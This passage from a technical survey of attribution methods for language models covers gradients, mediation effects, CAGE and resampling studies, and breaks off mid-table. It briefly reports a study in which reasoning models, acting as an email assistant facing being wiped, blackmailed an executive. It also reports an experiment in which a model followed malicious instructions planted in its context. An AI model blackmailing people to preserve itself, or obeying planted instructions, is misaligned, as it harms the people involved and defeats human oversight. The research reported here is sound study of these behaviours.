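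A gradient cannot fully answer the second question. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.001 as the capital of Australia, and changing one prompt token would raise its log-odds by 1. That token may well be the most salient in the prompt, yet the change would raise the probability only to 0.0027. The score shows where the model is most sensitive to small changes, which helps a developer choose what to edit. The developer still has to generate new outputs to test whether any edit would lead the model to write "Sydney".

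A supplied answer may add little to the explanation, as a mathematics example from Tenney and colleagues shows. The model set up the problem with the right numbers but calculated wrongly. The developer computed heatmaps for both the model's answer and the correct one, and both showed scores spread evenly over the earlier answers in the prompt. Removing some calculation notes from the prompt produced a more focused heatmap, but the model still got the calculation wrong.

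### One forced noun in a Dutch translation

Supplied text is more informative when it changes only one word. In the Dutch example from the first section, the model translated "The teacher loses her job" with the masculine noun *leraar* and the pronoun *zijn* ("his"). Sarti and colleagues replaced *leraar* with the gender-neutral *leerkracht* and compared the result with a version that has the correct pronoun, *haar* ("her").

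Their table of differences seems to compare *haar* after *leerkracht* with *zijn* after *leraar*. Adding the differences to the original scores gives the following values.

| | *zijn* after *leraar* | *haar* after *leerkracht* |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the pronoun | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Score of the Dutch noun | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Score of English "her" | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Score of English "teacher" | 0.03 | 0.02 |

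With the new noun, the model strongly favours the correct pronoun. This supports the suspicion that *leraar* contributed to the mistake, and it is better evidence than the original heatmap because it comes from changing the word and seeing what happens. The noun's score also more than doubles, while the score of "her", the only English word that indicates the teacher's gender, falls by half. However, the scores in each column are shares of a total, so a larger share for the noun leaves less for the other words.

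The same table implies that the model gave *leerkracht* a probability of about 0.05, compared with 0.28 for *leraar*. The explanation of *haar* therefore applies to a sentence the model would rarely begin by itself.

### When the supplied text is unnatural

Sarti and colleagues warn users about supplied text that differs greatly from what the model would normally write, and refer them to *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2021). That paper is about a common test in which a model scores two fixed sentences that differ in one detail. If the model gives the wrong sentence the higher probability, researchers may conclude that it tends to make that mistake.

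Vamvas and Sennrich checked this reasoning with two mistakes that English–German translation models almost never make. One is replacing an ordinary noun with *Ding* ("thing"). The other is using the genitive where German requires the dative, as in *seit des Tags* instead of *seit dem Tag* ("since the day"). They also tested two mistakes that models do make, which are dropping the negative prefix *un-* and leaving out a clause. For each mistake, they built one set of sentence pairs from human translations and another from commercial machine translations.

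They measured how unnatural each set was for a model by comparing the model's own best translation with whichever fixed sentence it scored higher. The discrepancy is the average difference in log-probability per token. A discrepancy of 1.2 means that the tokens of the model's own translation were typically 3.3 times as probable, and 0.3 means 1.35 times. The last two columns of the table show how often the models scored the wrong sentence higher. The distilled model is smaller and was trained on the larger model's translations.

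| Mistake | Source of the sentences | Discrepancy, standard model | Wrong preference, standard model | Wrong preference, distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ding* for a noun | Human | 1.2 | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| | Machine | 0.3 | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| Genitive for dative | Human | 1.3 | 4.6% | 8.8% |
| | Machine | 0.4 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Missing *un-* | Human | 1.3 | 6.0% | 21.7% |
| | Machine | 0.3 | 3.3% | 6.1% |
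| Missing clause | Human | 1.3 | 24.5% | 28.7% |
| | Machine | 0.3 | 12.3% | 13.7% |

When the test uses human sentences, the distilled model appears to get the genitive wrong in almost one case in eleven. With machine-written sentences, this false alarm nearly disappears, while the two real mistakes still show up. Some of the improvement may come from easier examples, because Vamvas and Sennrich dropped machine translations that they could not check automatically, which shrank the genitive set from 3,404 pairs to 635. They accept this bias because they want the test to resemble what models write.

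The study recommends machine-written text for predicting how a model will behave when it generates freely, while keeping human text for testing how well a model handles unlikely contexts. It did not test attribution scores, but extending its findings to them is a reasonable analogy because both methods rely on the probabilities of a fixed text. A user can calculate the same discrepancy before trusting a heatmap for supplied text.

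### A supplied text mistaken for the model's own

It is easy to lose track of which kind of text one is explaining. Captum's tutorial gives a Llama 2 chat model the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". The printed output continues "travel, golf, and hiking. Dave is a" and stops there at the length limit. The tutorial then describes its next step as computing an attribution for the previously generated output, but the target in the code is "playing guitar, hiking, and spending time with his family." The two texts may come from different runs.

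The tutorial describes the mostly positive scores as expected, on the grounds that the model is confident of generating this target by itself. The printed run does not support that. Later the tutorial openly switches to another supplied text, "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." The code for the gradient example reuses this target, so when the tutorial names "lives" as the most important word for predicting the rest of the sentence, the result applies to golf, hiking and cooking. (The prompt also lacks a chat template. Generation and scoring both omit it, so they are consistent with each other, but neither shows how the model would behave in a chat application.)

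This changes what the scores explain, though it doesn't make them wrong for the texts in the code. Printing the target's log-probability per token beside that of the generated text would show how much the two texts differ in likelihood under the model.

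## Which influences does a fixed output leave out?

When a program scores an output token, it holds the earlier output tokens fixed, even though the prompt may have determined them. In the Dutch translation from the first section, the model presumably wrote the masculine noun *leraar* because the English sentence contains "teacher", but the score for "teacher" in the row for *zijn* ("his") doesn't include that effect. The scores leave out token-mediated influence, which is the effect the prompt has on a later token by changing which earlier output tokens the model writes.

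### A model with two output tokens

Suppose a prompt consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a model writes two tokens. The first is A with probability $s(x_1)$ and otherwise B, where $s(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$ is the logistic function. The second is C with probability $s(2 + x_2)$ after A and $s(-2 + x_2)$ after B. Both numbers are currently 0, so A and B are equally likely, and C has a probability of 0.88 after A and 0.12 after B. $x_1$ can affect the probability of C only through the first token.

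The model writes "A C", and we want to know what made C likely. The derivative of $\log s(u)$ is $1 - s(u)$, so with A fixed the gradient is 0 for $x_1$ and $1 - 0.88 = 0.12$ for $x_2$.

If the first token runs free, the probability of C is

$$P(C) = s(x_1)\,s(2 + x_2) + \big(1 - s(x_1)\big)\,s(-2 + x_2) = 0.5$$

Raising $x_1$ moves probability from B to A at a rate of 0.25 per unit, and C is 0.76 more probable after A than after B. So $P(C)$ rises at a rate of 0.19 per unit, and dividing by $P(C) = 0.5$ gives a log-probability gradient of 0.38. The same calculation for $x_2$ gives 0.21.

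| Scored quantity | Gradient for $x_1$ | Gradient for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of C, with A fixed | 0 | 0.12 |
| Log-probability of C, with B fixed | 0 | 0.88 |
| Log-probability of C, first token running free | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Log-probability of A and C together | 0.5 | 0.12 |

Fixing the output reverses the ranking. The zero for $x_1$ is correct, because $x_1$ makes no difference to C once A is in place. But it leaves out any influence $x_1$ had on C through A.

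Scoring both output tokens together gives $x_1$ a score of 0.5, but that score is for the pair. Suppose we change the model so that C also has a probability of 0.88 after B. The first output token then no longer affects the probability of C, so neither does $x_1$, yet the joint score for $x_1$ is still 0.5.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

Causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics, divides the effect of a cause on an outcome into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and a part that does not. Here the cause is the prompt, the mediator is the output prefix, and the outcome is the probability of the target token.

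Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first published in 2001, defines the terms. The total effect is the change in the outcome when the cause changes and everything else is free to respond. The controlled direct effect is the change when the mediator stays at a chosen value $m$. For a prompt that changes from $x^*$ to $x$, it is

$$\text{CDE}(m) = p(c \mid x, m) - p(c \mid x^*, m)$$

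A teacher-forced gradient of the probability is the same direct effect for a vanishingly small change in the prompt, with the given output prefix as $m$. "Direct" here means only that the output tokens stay the same. The gradient still includes routes through the hidden states at those tokens' positions.

The controlled direct effect depends on the value of the mediator. In Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the treatment works only with aspirin. The treatment therefore has no direct effect if aspirin is held at zero, but it does if aspirin is held at some other level. Similarly, the gradient for $x_2$ in the two-token model is 0.12 with A fixed and 0.88 with B fixed.

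Pearl also defines natural effects, in which the mediator takes the value it would have had under one of the two conditions. The natural direct effect combines the new prompt with output prefixes the model would have written under the old one. The natural indirect effect combines the old prompt with prefixes written under the new one, so it measures token-mediated influence. The table gives all of these for an edit that raises both $x_1$ and $x_2$ from 0 to 1.

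| Effect on the probability of C | First token | Prompt used for the second token | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | As under the new prompt | New | 0.27 |
| Controlled direct, at A | A | New | 0.07 |
| Controlled direct, at B | B | New | 0.15 |
| Natural direct | As under the old prompt | New | 0.11 |
| Natural indirect | As under the new prompt | Old | 0.18 |

The natural effects sum to 0.29, not 0.27, because the new prompt makes A more common and a higher $x_2$ helps less after A. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) gives a decomposition that adds up exactly. It keeps the natural direct effect of 0.11 but measures the indirect effect with the new prompt in place for the second token, which gives 0.16.

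The direct and indirect effects can also have opposite signs. Pearl describes a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill also reduces clots indirectly by preventing pregnancies, which promote them. Similarly, a prompt instruction could directly make an answer more likely while leading the model to write reasoning that makes it less likely.

Pearl's main point is that holding variables constant can isolate a direct effect but never an indirect one, because no choice of constants blocks the direct path. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) includes the controlled direct effect in a table of frameworks, with a question mark in the column for its indirect effect. A better choice of fixed text therefore would not reveal the influence that passes through the output tokens.

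Natural effects are hard to measure in people, because we cannot know how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment. They are easier to measure in a language model, because a program can generate output prefixes from the new prompt, paste them after the old one and score the target token. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applies this to problems that a model solves step by step, with the written reasoning as the mediator. It changes the problem while keeping the reasoning fixed to measure the direct effect, and generates reasoning for both versions of the problem to measure the indirect effect.

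### The free-running gradient as an average over fixed outputs

Teacher-forced gradients do contain the information needed for the free-running one, but it is spread over many outputs. Let $c$ be the target token and $z$ the output prefix. The probability of $c$ is a sum over all prefixes, so

$$\nabla \log P(c \mid x) = \frac{\sum_z \nabla p(z, c \mid x)}{P(c \mid x)} = \sum_z \frac{p(z, c \mid x)}{P(c \mid x)}\,\nabla \log p(z, c \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid c, x)\,\nabla \log p(z, c \mid x)$$

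The second step uses the rule that the gradient of $p$ is $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$. The result is an average of whole-sequence teacher-forced gradients, each weighted by the probability of its prefix given that the target token follows. In the two-token model, 88% of the outputs that end in C begin with A.

| Output | Weight | Gradient for $x_1$ | Gradient for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A C | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
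| B C | 0.12 | −0.5 | 0.88 |
| Weighted average | | 0.38 | 0.21 |

The average matches the free-running gradients above. In the altered model, where C is equally likely after either token, the weights are 0.5 each and both outputs give $x_2$ a gradient of 0.12. The average for $x_1$ is then 0, as it should be.

If a model has written an output that ends in C, that output is itself a random draw with these weights, provided the sampler used the model's own probabilities. Its whole-sequence gradient is therefore right on average as an estimate of the free-running gradient for C. But a single draw can be very far off. In the altered model, each output gives $x_1$ either 0.5 or −0.5, and only the average over many outputs shows that $x_1$ doesn't matter. (The identity holds for signed gradients and for gradient times input, but not for norms.)

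Splitting each whole-sequence log-probability into a part for the prefix and a part for the target token gives

$$\nabla \log P(c \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid c, x)\,\nabla \log p(c \mid z, x) + \sum_z \big[\,p(z \mid c, x) - p(z \mid x)\,\big]\,\nabla \log p(z \mid x)$$

Subtracting $p(z \mid x)$ in the second sum doesn't change the sum's value, because the gradients of $\log p(z \mid x)$ average to zero under the model's own probabilities, as an earlier section showed. The first sum averages the usual teacher-forced gradients for the target token. The second sum is the token-mediated part, which is zero if the target token is equally likely after every prefix. It grows when some prefixes lead to the target far more often than others and the prompt affects which of them the model writes.

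Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) use the same identity in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* to train models on questions with known answers. They take gradients with respect to the model's weights instead of the prompt, and $z$ is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They assume that the reasoning completely determines the answer, so the first sum is zero. Under that assumption, all of the prompt's influence on the answer is token-mediated, and a teacher-forced gradient for the answer alone would be zero for every prompt token.

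The weights are hard to compute because there are too many possible texts to enumerate. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) treats reasoning as sampling from this same distribution. It trains a model to sample the text that comes between a question and an answer, given both.

A whole-response score for one fixed text is a single term of the average. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes a version of this score for large changes to the prompt. It runs a model on the same response twice, once with the original prompt and once with the tokens to be explained masked, and records how far the log-probability of the entire response, including its reasoning, falls. A modified backward pass then divides this difference among the masked tokens, using average slopes between the two runs instead of derivatives. The scores are signed and sum exactly to the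 difference.

This gives prompt tokens credit for shaping the reasoning, but also for affecting wording that had no bearing on the answer, as with the 0.5 for $x_1$ in the altered model. Averaging over many responses with the same answer would not quite fix that, because for large changes the average overshoots the change in the answer's log-probability. The excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of reasoning that lead to that answer with and without the masked tokens.

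### Reasoning written before an answer

Many current models write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, which is called chain of thought. If the reasoning ends with "so there are 12 apples left" and that line is held fixed, the answer "12" may depend very little on the question, even though the line depends on the question.

In *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023) compared attribution scores under two versions of a prompt. The worked examples in one version gave only the answer, while those in the other included reasoning before the answer. They gave GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, 50 questions from each of four datasets, covering film reviews, coin flips, school mathematics and common sense. They marked the words in each question that a person would consider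 relevant, then scored those words for the final answer token using gradient norms and gradient times input, each in ordinary and contrastive form.

Reasoning lowered the scores of the relevant words on all four datasets and with all four methods. Wu and colleagues suggest this happens because the model has to spread its attention over a longer text. That could be part of the reason, but we would also expect a drop if part of the question's influence now passes through the reasoning text, which the gradient treats as fixed. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the scores cover only the final token of each output.

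They also found that the scores varied less when they reworded the questions or sampled new outputs, and read this as greater robustness. However, smaller scores vary less in absolute terms even if nothing else changes. At this size, reasoning also did not improve accuracy on most of the datasets, so the model may not have made much use of the reasoning it wrote.

Studies that measure direct and indirect effects separately make it easier to judge how much a fixed output leaves out. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) inserted hints about the answer into questions and estimated how much of each hint's effect passed through the written reasoning. For a hint attributed to a professor, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero in several settings with Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B, and sometimes larger than the direct effect. For a hint hidden in metadata, the direct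 effect usually dominated. In Qwen-3-32B, the metadata hint's indirect effect was negative, meaning that its effect through the reasoning made the hinted answer less likely, much as in Pearl's example of the pill. A teacher-forced score for the answer could therefore rank two hints correctly by direct effect but incorrectly by total effect.

In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when tracing answers back to a long prompt. They had Qwen-3 8B retrieve several items scattered through a text, with and without written reasoning, and scored the answer tokens with AttnLRP, a form of relevance propagation. As the reasoning grew longer, the reasoning's share of the total score rose from about 80% to over 90%. Of the prompt tokens known to hold the needed information, 26% were among the top-scoring 10% when the model answered directly, compared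 with under 10% when it wrote out its reasoning.

This second ranking excludes the model's own tokens, so the drop cannot come only from reasoning tokens taking the top places. The order of the prompt tokens themselves got worse. The same pattern appears in the two-token model, where $x_1$ drops to the bottom of the ranking once it has had its effect.

Other studies score the reasoning steps instead of the prompt. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) uses gradients to measure how much each step influences later ones and to select a small core of steps. Plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients gave similar cores, with integrated gradients only slightly better despite needing much more computation. But all three methods keep the text fixed, so their agreement is not evidence about influences that all three leave out. *Segment-Level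 Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) scores segments of reasoning with integrated gradients and describes the method as capturing both direct and indirect influences. The method does capture indirect influences that pass through the network's hidden states, but not an early segment's influence on which segments the model writes later.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) state this limit more explicitly in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They remove one step at a time from a fixed text and measure how the log-probability of each later step changes. They call the result "local causality" because it concerns a single text. Measuring effects on the distribution of texts requires generating the reasoning again, as Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) do in *Thought Anchors*.

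### CAGE: passing credit back along the output

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose CAGE, a method that counts the prompt's influence on intermediate tokens without generating anything new. CAGE starts from a full matrix of scores, including scores for the output prefix, which any attribution method can supply. It sets negative scores to zero and divides each row by its total. The result is a graph with an arrow from each token to every later output token, and the weights of the arrows into any output token sum to one.

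The influence of one token on another is then the sum over all paths between them, where each path contributes the product of its weights. If $A$ is the matrix of weights, with rows of zeros for the prompt tokens, the path sums are

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. $A$ holds the direct arrows, $A^2$ the paths with one token in between, and so on. The series ends by itself because arrows only point forward in the text.

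Take a prompt with two tokens, $p$ and $q$, and an output of three tokens with these weights:

| Output token | $p$ | $q$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | CAGE total for $p$ | CAGE total for $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 0.8 | 0.2 | | | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| $y_2$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| $y_3$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

Judged by the direct weights, $p$ and $q$ are equally important for $y_3$. CAGE adds three more paths for $p$: $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ through $y_1$, $0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.06$ through $y_2$, and $0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.29$ through both. The total is 0.61, while the same sum for $q$ gives 0.39. (The paper also prints a formula for a single row that, taken literally, allows only one token in between. Here it would give 0.32 to each prompt token and hide the difference.)

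Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual practice of adding up the direct prompt scores, using five base methods and four models with three to eight billion parameters. In one test, they removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and tracked the probability of the original output. A smaller area under the resulting curve is better, and CAGE had the smaller area in all 120 comparisons. The average improvement was 11% on MoreHopQA, a set of multi-step questions, and Facts, in which the output lists some of the statements in the prompt. It was 16% on mathematics problems. The table gives the areas for two base methods on the larger models.

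| Dataset | Model | Integrated gradients, direct | Integrated gradients, CAGE | Deletion, direct | Deletion, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoreHopQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.474 | 0.412 | 0.341 | 0.307 |
| MoreHopQA | Qwen 3 8B | 0.395 | 0.361 | 0.305 | 0.230 |
| Facts | Llama 3 8B | 0.299 | 0.290 | 0.245 | 0.227 |
| Facts | Qwen 3 8B | 0.210 | 0.202 | 0.207 | 0.159 |
| Mathematics | Llama 3 8B | 0.429 | 0.412 | 0.285 | 0.221 |
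| Mathematics | Qwen 3 8B | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.195 | 0.154 |

The gains for integrated gradients are mostly small. A second test, on the mathematics problems alone, shows the same pattern. Walker and Ewetz inserted irrelevant sentences into each problem and counted a relevant sentence as covered if its share of the attribution was between half and one and a half times an equal share. CAGE scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. Most of the improvement came from the methods that alter the text. Averaged over the four models, coverage rose from 0.23 to 0.43 for deletion, but only from 0.42 to 0.45 for integrated gradients. Coverage is also higher when the attribution is spread evenly over the relevant sentences, and averaging along many paths tends to even out the scores whether or not the model used the sentences equally.

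### What the graph assumes

Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction, not an account of the model's internal computation. They defend the assumptions that influence is never negative, that each token's incoming influence sums to one, and that influence multiplies along a path. Without the first two, negative values flip signs along a path and large values can explode.

They tested this on 100 MoreHopQA questions with Qwen 3 8B. With deletion as the base method, the area (lower is better) was 0.186 under both constraints, 0.212 without the division by row totals, and 0.214 with neither constraint. With integrated gradients multiplied by attention weights, the areas were 0.351, 0.346 and 0.354, so dropping the division helped slightly. Their conclusion that relaxing the constraints consistently hurts is too strong for the gradient-based method.

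The constraints also discard information. If a phrase in the prompt made an intermediate step less likely, CAGE records no influence from that phrase on that step. Dividing by row totals removes any record of how strongly the prompt determined a token, so a comma that the model would have written after almost any prompt passes on all the credit it receives, just as a decisive number does.

A more basic limitation is that CAGE passes credit along one fixed output and does not account for what else the model would have written. Suppose the two-token model outputs "A C", and the row for C assigns 0.6 to A and 0.4 to $x_2$. The row for A assigns everything to $x_1$, so CAGE gives $x_1$ a total of 0.6. In the altered model, C is just as likely after B as after A, but $x_1$ still has the same effect on A, and $x_2$ still has the same effect on C after A. CAGE therefore produces the same graph and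 the same 0.6, unless the base method happens to replace A with B. Yet the free-running gradient for $x_1$ is 0.38 in the original model and 0 in the altered one.

CAGE thus shows a route by which the prompt could have influenced the answer, but it doesn't measure how much the answer depended on that route. The deletion tests can't measure this either, because they also track the probability of the original output. In the Facts test, Walker and Ewetz supplied that output instead of having the model generate it.

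Three other methods of this kind have the same limitation, because they follow a text that already exists. Pan and colleagues score the answer first, then use the scores of the reasoning tokens as weights for a second round that traces those tokens back to the prompt. This is much faster than building a full matrix. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) sums over paths for models that process images and text, and *Tokengeist* (2026) traces influence recursively through the turns of a conversation.

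Walker and Ewetz criticize earlier methods for discarding all influence between output tokens. The criticism is fair for Captum, which drops the scores for the output prefix, but not for Inseq, whose default for decoder-only models already provides the scores that CAGE needs. The prompt's direct scores also capture more than the criticism implies, because they include influence that passes through the hidden states at the output positions.

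CAGE may even count some of this influence twice. When the base method blanks out a generated sentence, it also removes any prompt information that the sentence's hidden states carried forward. That information already contributes to the prompt's direct score, and CAGE adds it again when it counts the prompt's influence through the sentence.

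## How can free-running generation be explained instead?

The most direct way to learn how a prompt affects free-running generation is to change the prompt and generate a new output. This takes a lot of compute, so several methods vary only part of the process. Those that use the least compute rescore the original output under a changed prompt, while those that use the most generate thousands of new outputs.

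### Changing the prompt but keeping the output

In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) randomly delete sentences from the documents in a prompt, giving each sentence a one-half chance of deletion, and measure how probable the original response remains. After at least 32 trials, they convert the probabilities to log-odds and fit a linear model to them. The model has one weight per sentence, which is that sentence's attribution score.

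One example is a response about the weather in Antarctica, based on a context of 98 sentences. Normally, 32 measurements can't determine 98 weights, so the fitting procedure, LASSO, favours solutions in which most weights are zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In this example, two sentences were mainly responsible, and deleting both had about the same effect as adding up the effects of deleting each one separately.

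Random deletion also handles repetition. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the log-odds of the response are 5 if at least one is present and −5 if both are missing. Deleting either sentence alone changes nothing, so a method that deletes one at a time scores both 0. In random trials, the other sentence is missing half the time, and deleting the remaining one then lowers the log-odds by 10. A linear fit therefore gives each sentence a score of 5.

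To explain one statement within a response, ContextCite computes the statement's probability given the original response up to that point, so it omits token-mediated influence, as a teacher-forced gradient does. It improves on the gradient by measuring the effects of large changes to the prompt instead of extrapolating from tiny ones. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted malicious instructions in a context and the model followed them, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. This is good evidence because the experimenters knew the cause in advance.

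Its successor, AT2, replaces most of the trials with attention weights, which a transformer computes anyway. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* gives each attention head a coefficient and scores a sentence by adding up the attention it receives from each head, weighted by these coefficients. If one head has a coefficient of 2 and places 0.3 of its attention on the sentence, and another has a coefficient of 0.1 and places 0.5, the score is $0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65$. Learning the coefficients took 32 deletion trials on each of 2,000 examples, or about 64,000 forward passes. Each attribution then took less than half the time of one forward pass. After roughly 2,000 attributions, the method has used less compute in total than running 32 trials for every response.

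AT2 predicted the effects of deletions about as well as ContextCite did with many trials, and better than a gradient norm did. It can also score the sentences of a model's own reasoning, but that reasoning is also a fixed text.

### Generating a new text and comparing it with the old one

The text-only measures in MExGen, a framework from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, compare the original output with a new one generated from each altered prompt. Some compare the two texts' embeddings, and another estimates whether one text implies the other. Two more give the new text to a separate summarisation model and compute the probability that model assigns to the original output. These two measures still use teacher forcing, but in a different model from the one under study.

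MExGen's log-probability score needs more information from the model, possibly the logits for the entire vocabulary. Many services report probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, and altering the prompt can make a token from the original output too improbable to be among them.

The two approaches agree only moderately. Attributions from one of the measures based on a summarisation model had a cosine similarity of about 0.61 with the log-probability attributions on news summaries, and 0.78 on question answering. The text measures agreed more closely with one another. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probabilities where available, because those attributions performed most reliably across different evaluation methods.

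In a user study, they asked 88 practitioners which explanation better showed how the model had produced a summary. 55% chose the one based on BERTScore, a text measure that matches the tokens of two texts by their embeddings, and 35% chose the one based on log-probabilities. (These figures are for one of the two attribution algorithms in that part of the study, and the other gave similar results.) But the practitioners could not see inside the model, so their choices show only which explanation looked right to them.

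A single new text is also a crude measure of the effect of changing the prompt. With greedy selection, whether the output changes at all may depend on how close two candidate tokens were to a tie. With random sampling, outputs can differ even when the prompt stays the same, so part of any difference may be due to chance. A general similarity measure also gives little weight to a change from "12 apples" to "13 apples", which may be the only change that matters.

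### Resampling many continuations

Bogdan and colleagues avoid these problems by generating many outputs and comparing only the final answers. They chose ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect reasoning text for each. The 20 texts averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they ran the model 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it, then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers. The runs from just after one sentence can also serve as the runs from just before the next, so covering every sentence would take about 288,000 continuations.

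When the model restarts, it often writes much the same sentence again, and such runs provide little evidence of the sentence's effect. The researchers therefore count only runs in which the replacement has a different meaning, judged by the similarity of sentence embeddings.

The sentences with the largest effects, called thought anchors, mostly set out a plan or reconsider an earlier step. Calculations matter less. Earlier studies often used a test that needs less compute, which interrupts the reasoning and forces an immediate answer. By that test, calculations matter most.

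One problem, finding how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has, shows why the results differ. The model first gets 20 by counting four bits for each of the five digits, but the correct answer is 19 because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. Sentence 13 introduces a plan to convert the number to decimal, and the share of correct answers among the resampled runs rises sharply. If the model has to answer right after sentence 13, the effect disappears because the conversion has not happened yet.

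The same study also tested a method that keeps the text fixed. Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the predictions in later sentences changed, which approximates the direct effect. Over the 20 texts, the results had an average rank correlation of only 0.20 with those from resampling, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial, given the noise and the difference between direct and total effects. Even so, a ranking from a fixed text could differ greatly from one based on resampling. If token-mediated influence causes part of the difference, we would expect a higher correlation at short distances, where that influence has less room to build up.

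A later paper, *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), looks for thought anchors without resampling, in order to alter them and make a model's published reasoning less useful for training another model. It picks the sentences that receive the most attention from much later ones, which is another measure from the original study. In that study, the measure had a correlation of 0.22 with a sentence's resampled effect on later sentences, so it may often pick sentences that have little effect on later ones.

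### Why one reasoning text is not enough

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single reasoning text is not enough to support causal claims. A reasoning model makes random choices as it writes, so any one text is only one of many it could have written. Reading that text cannot show whether, without a given sentence, the model would have reached the same answer or made the same point a few lines later.

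They tested this on a scenario in which a model works as a company's email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to wipe it that afternoon is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 reasoning texts that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. They also measured each sentence's resilience, which is the number of times they had to remove its content before it stayed out of the text.

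Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, taking one to four attempts. When they stayed out, the distribution of outcomes shifted only slightly, with a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. If blackmail happened in about half the runs, 0.003 would correspond to a shift of about four percentage points. Two sets of 100 equally likely yes-or-no outcomes have an average divergence of about 0.01 by chance, so this is best read as no detectable effect. Macar and colleagues also call it a null finding and do not claim that it settles whether models act to preserve themselves.

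Sentences that set out a plan had larger effects, but the measure can overstate their influence because it keeps only runs in which the sentence's content never reappears. If the sentence proposes threatening the executive by email, a run that never returns to this idea is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever caused the model to drop it.

Researchers often insert their own sentences into a model's reasoning to see what changes, but text that doesn't fit can make the reasoning seem less important than it is. Macar and colleagues compared handwritten sentences, and sentences taken from other reasoning texts, with ones the model wrote at that point. In the blackmail scenario, 25% to 28% of the handwritten or borrowed insertions had no visible effect on the text that followed, compared with 11% of the model's own. The model's own sentences also had much larger effects on the final decision.

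Influence may also be spread across many sentences, so that no single one stands out. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a professor's wrong suggestion attached. They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a reasoning text that followed the hint without mentioning it. To measure the influence carried by the written text, they removed the hint from each question, added the first part of the reasoning, and sampled 100 answers at every cut-off point. The share of answers matching the hint usually rose gradually as they included more sentences. Across the full set of texts, hinted models also wrote "Wait" 30% less often, so the hint may work partly by making the model less likely to reconsider its answer in writing.

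Resampling doesn't always need 100 runs per sentence. To study hiring decisions, the same team generated 500 reasoning texts for each version of a résumé, restarted generation once from every sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings across texts. Descriptions of the candidate as overqualified pushed the model towards rejection. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect of its own, because the earlier text had already determined the outcome.

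### The gradient of an expected outcome

Gradients can also describe free-running generation if we differentiate an average over outputs instead of the score of one output. Let $r(y)$ be a number that describes an output. For the menu prompt, it could be 1 if the model recommends a dish that the diner can't eat and 0 otherwise, so that its average is the rate of bad recommendations. For a prompt token's embedding $x_i$,

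$$\nabla_{x_i}\, \mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla_{x_i}\, p(y \mid x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, r(y)\, \nabla_{x_i} \log p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(y)\,\nabla_{x_i} \log p(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

To estimate the result, a program samples outputs, computes the teacher-forced gradient for each whole output, multiplies it by $r$, and averages. Each output stays fixed while the program differentiates its score, but the average accounts for the prompt's influence on which outputs occur. $r$ doesn't need to be differentiable, so it can be a simple program, another model's verdict or a human rating.

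Subtracting a constant $b$, called a baseline, from $r$ can make the estimate much less noisy. It leaves the average unchanged because the gradients of $\log p(y \mid x)$ average to zero under the model's own probabilities. (This baseline is unrelated to the baseline input of integrated gradients.) The two-token model from the previous section shows the difference. Let $r$ be 1 if the second token is C, and let D stand for any other second token.

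| Output | Probability | Gradient for $x_1$ | Gradient times $r$ | Gradient times $(r - 0.5)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
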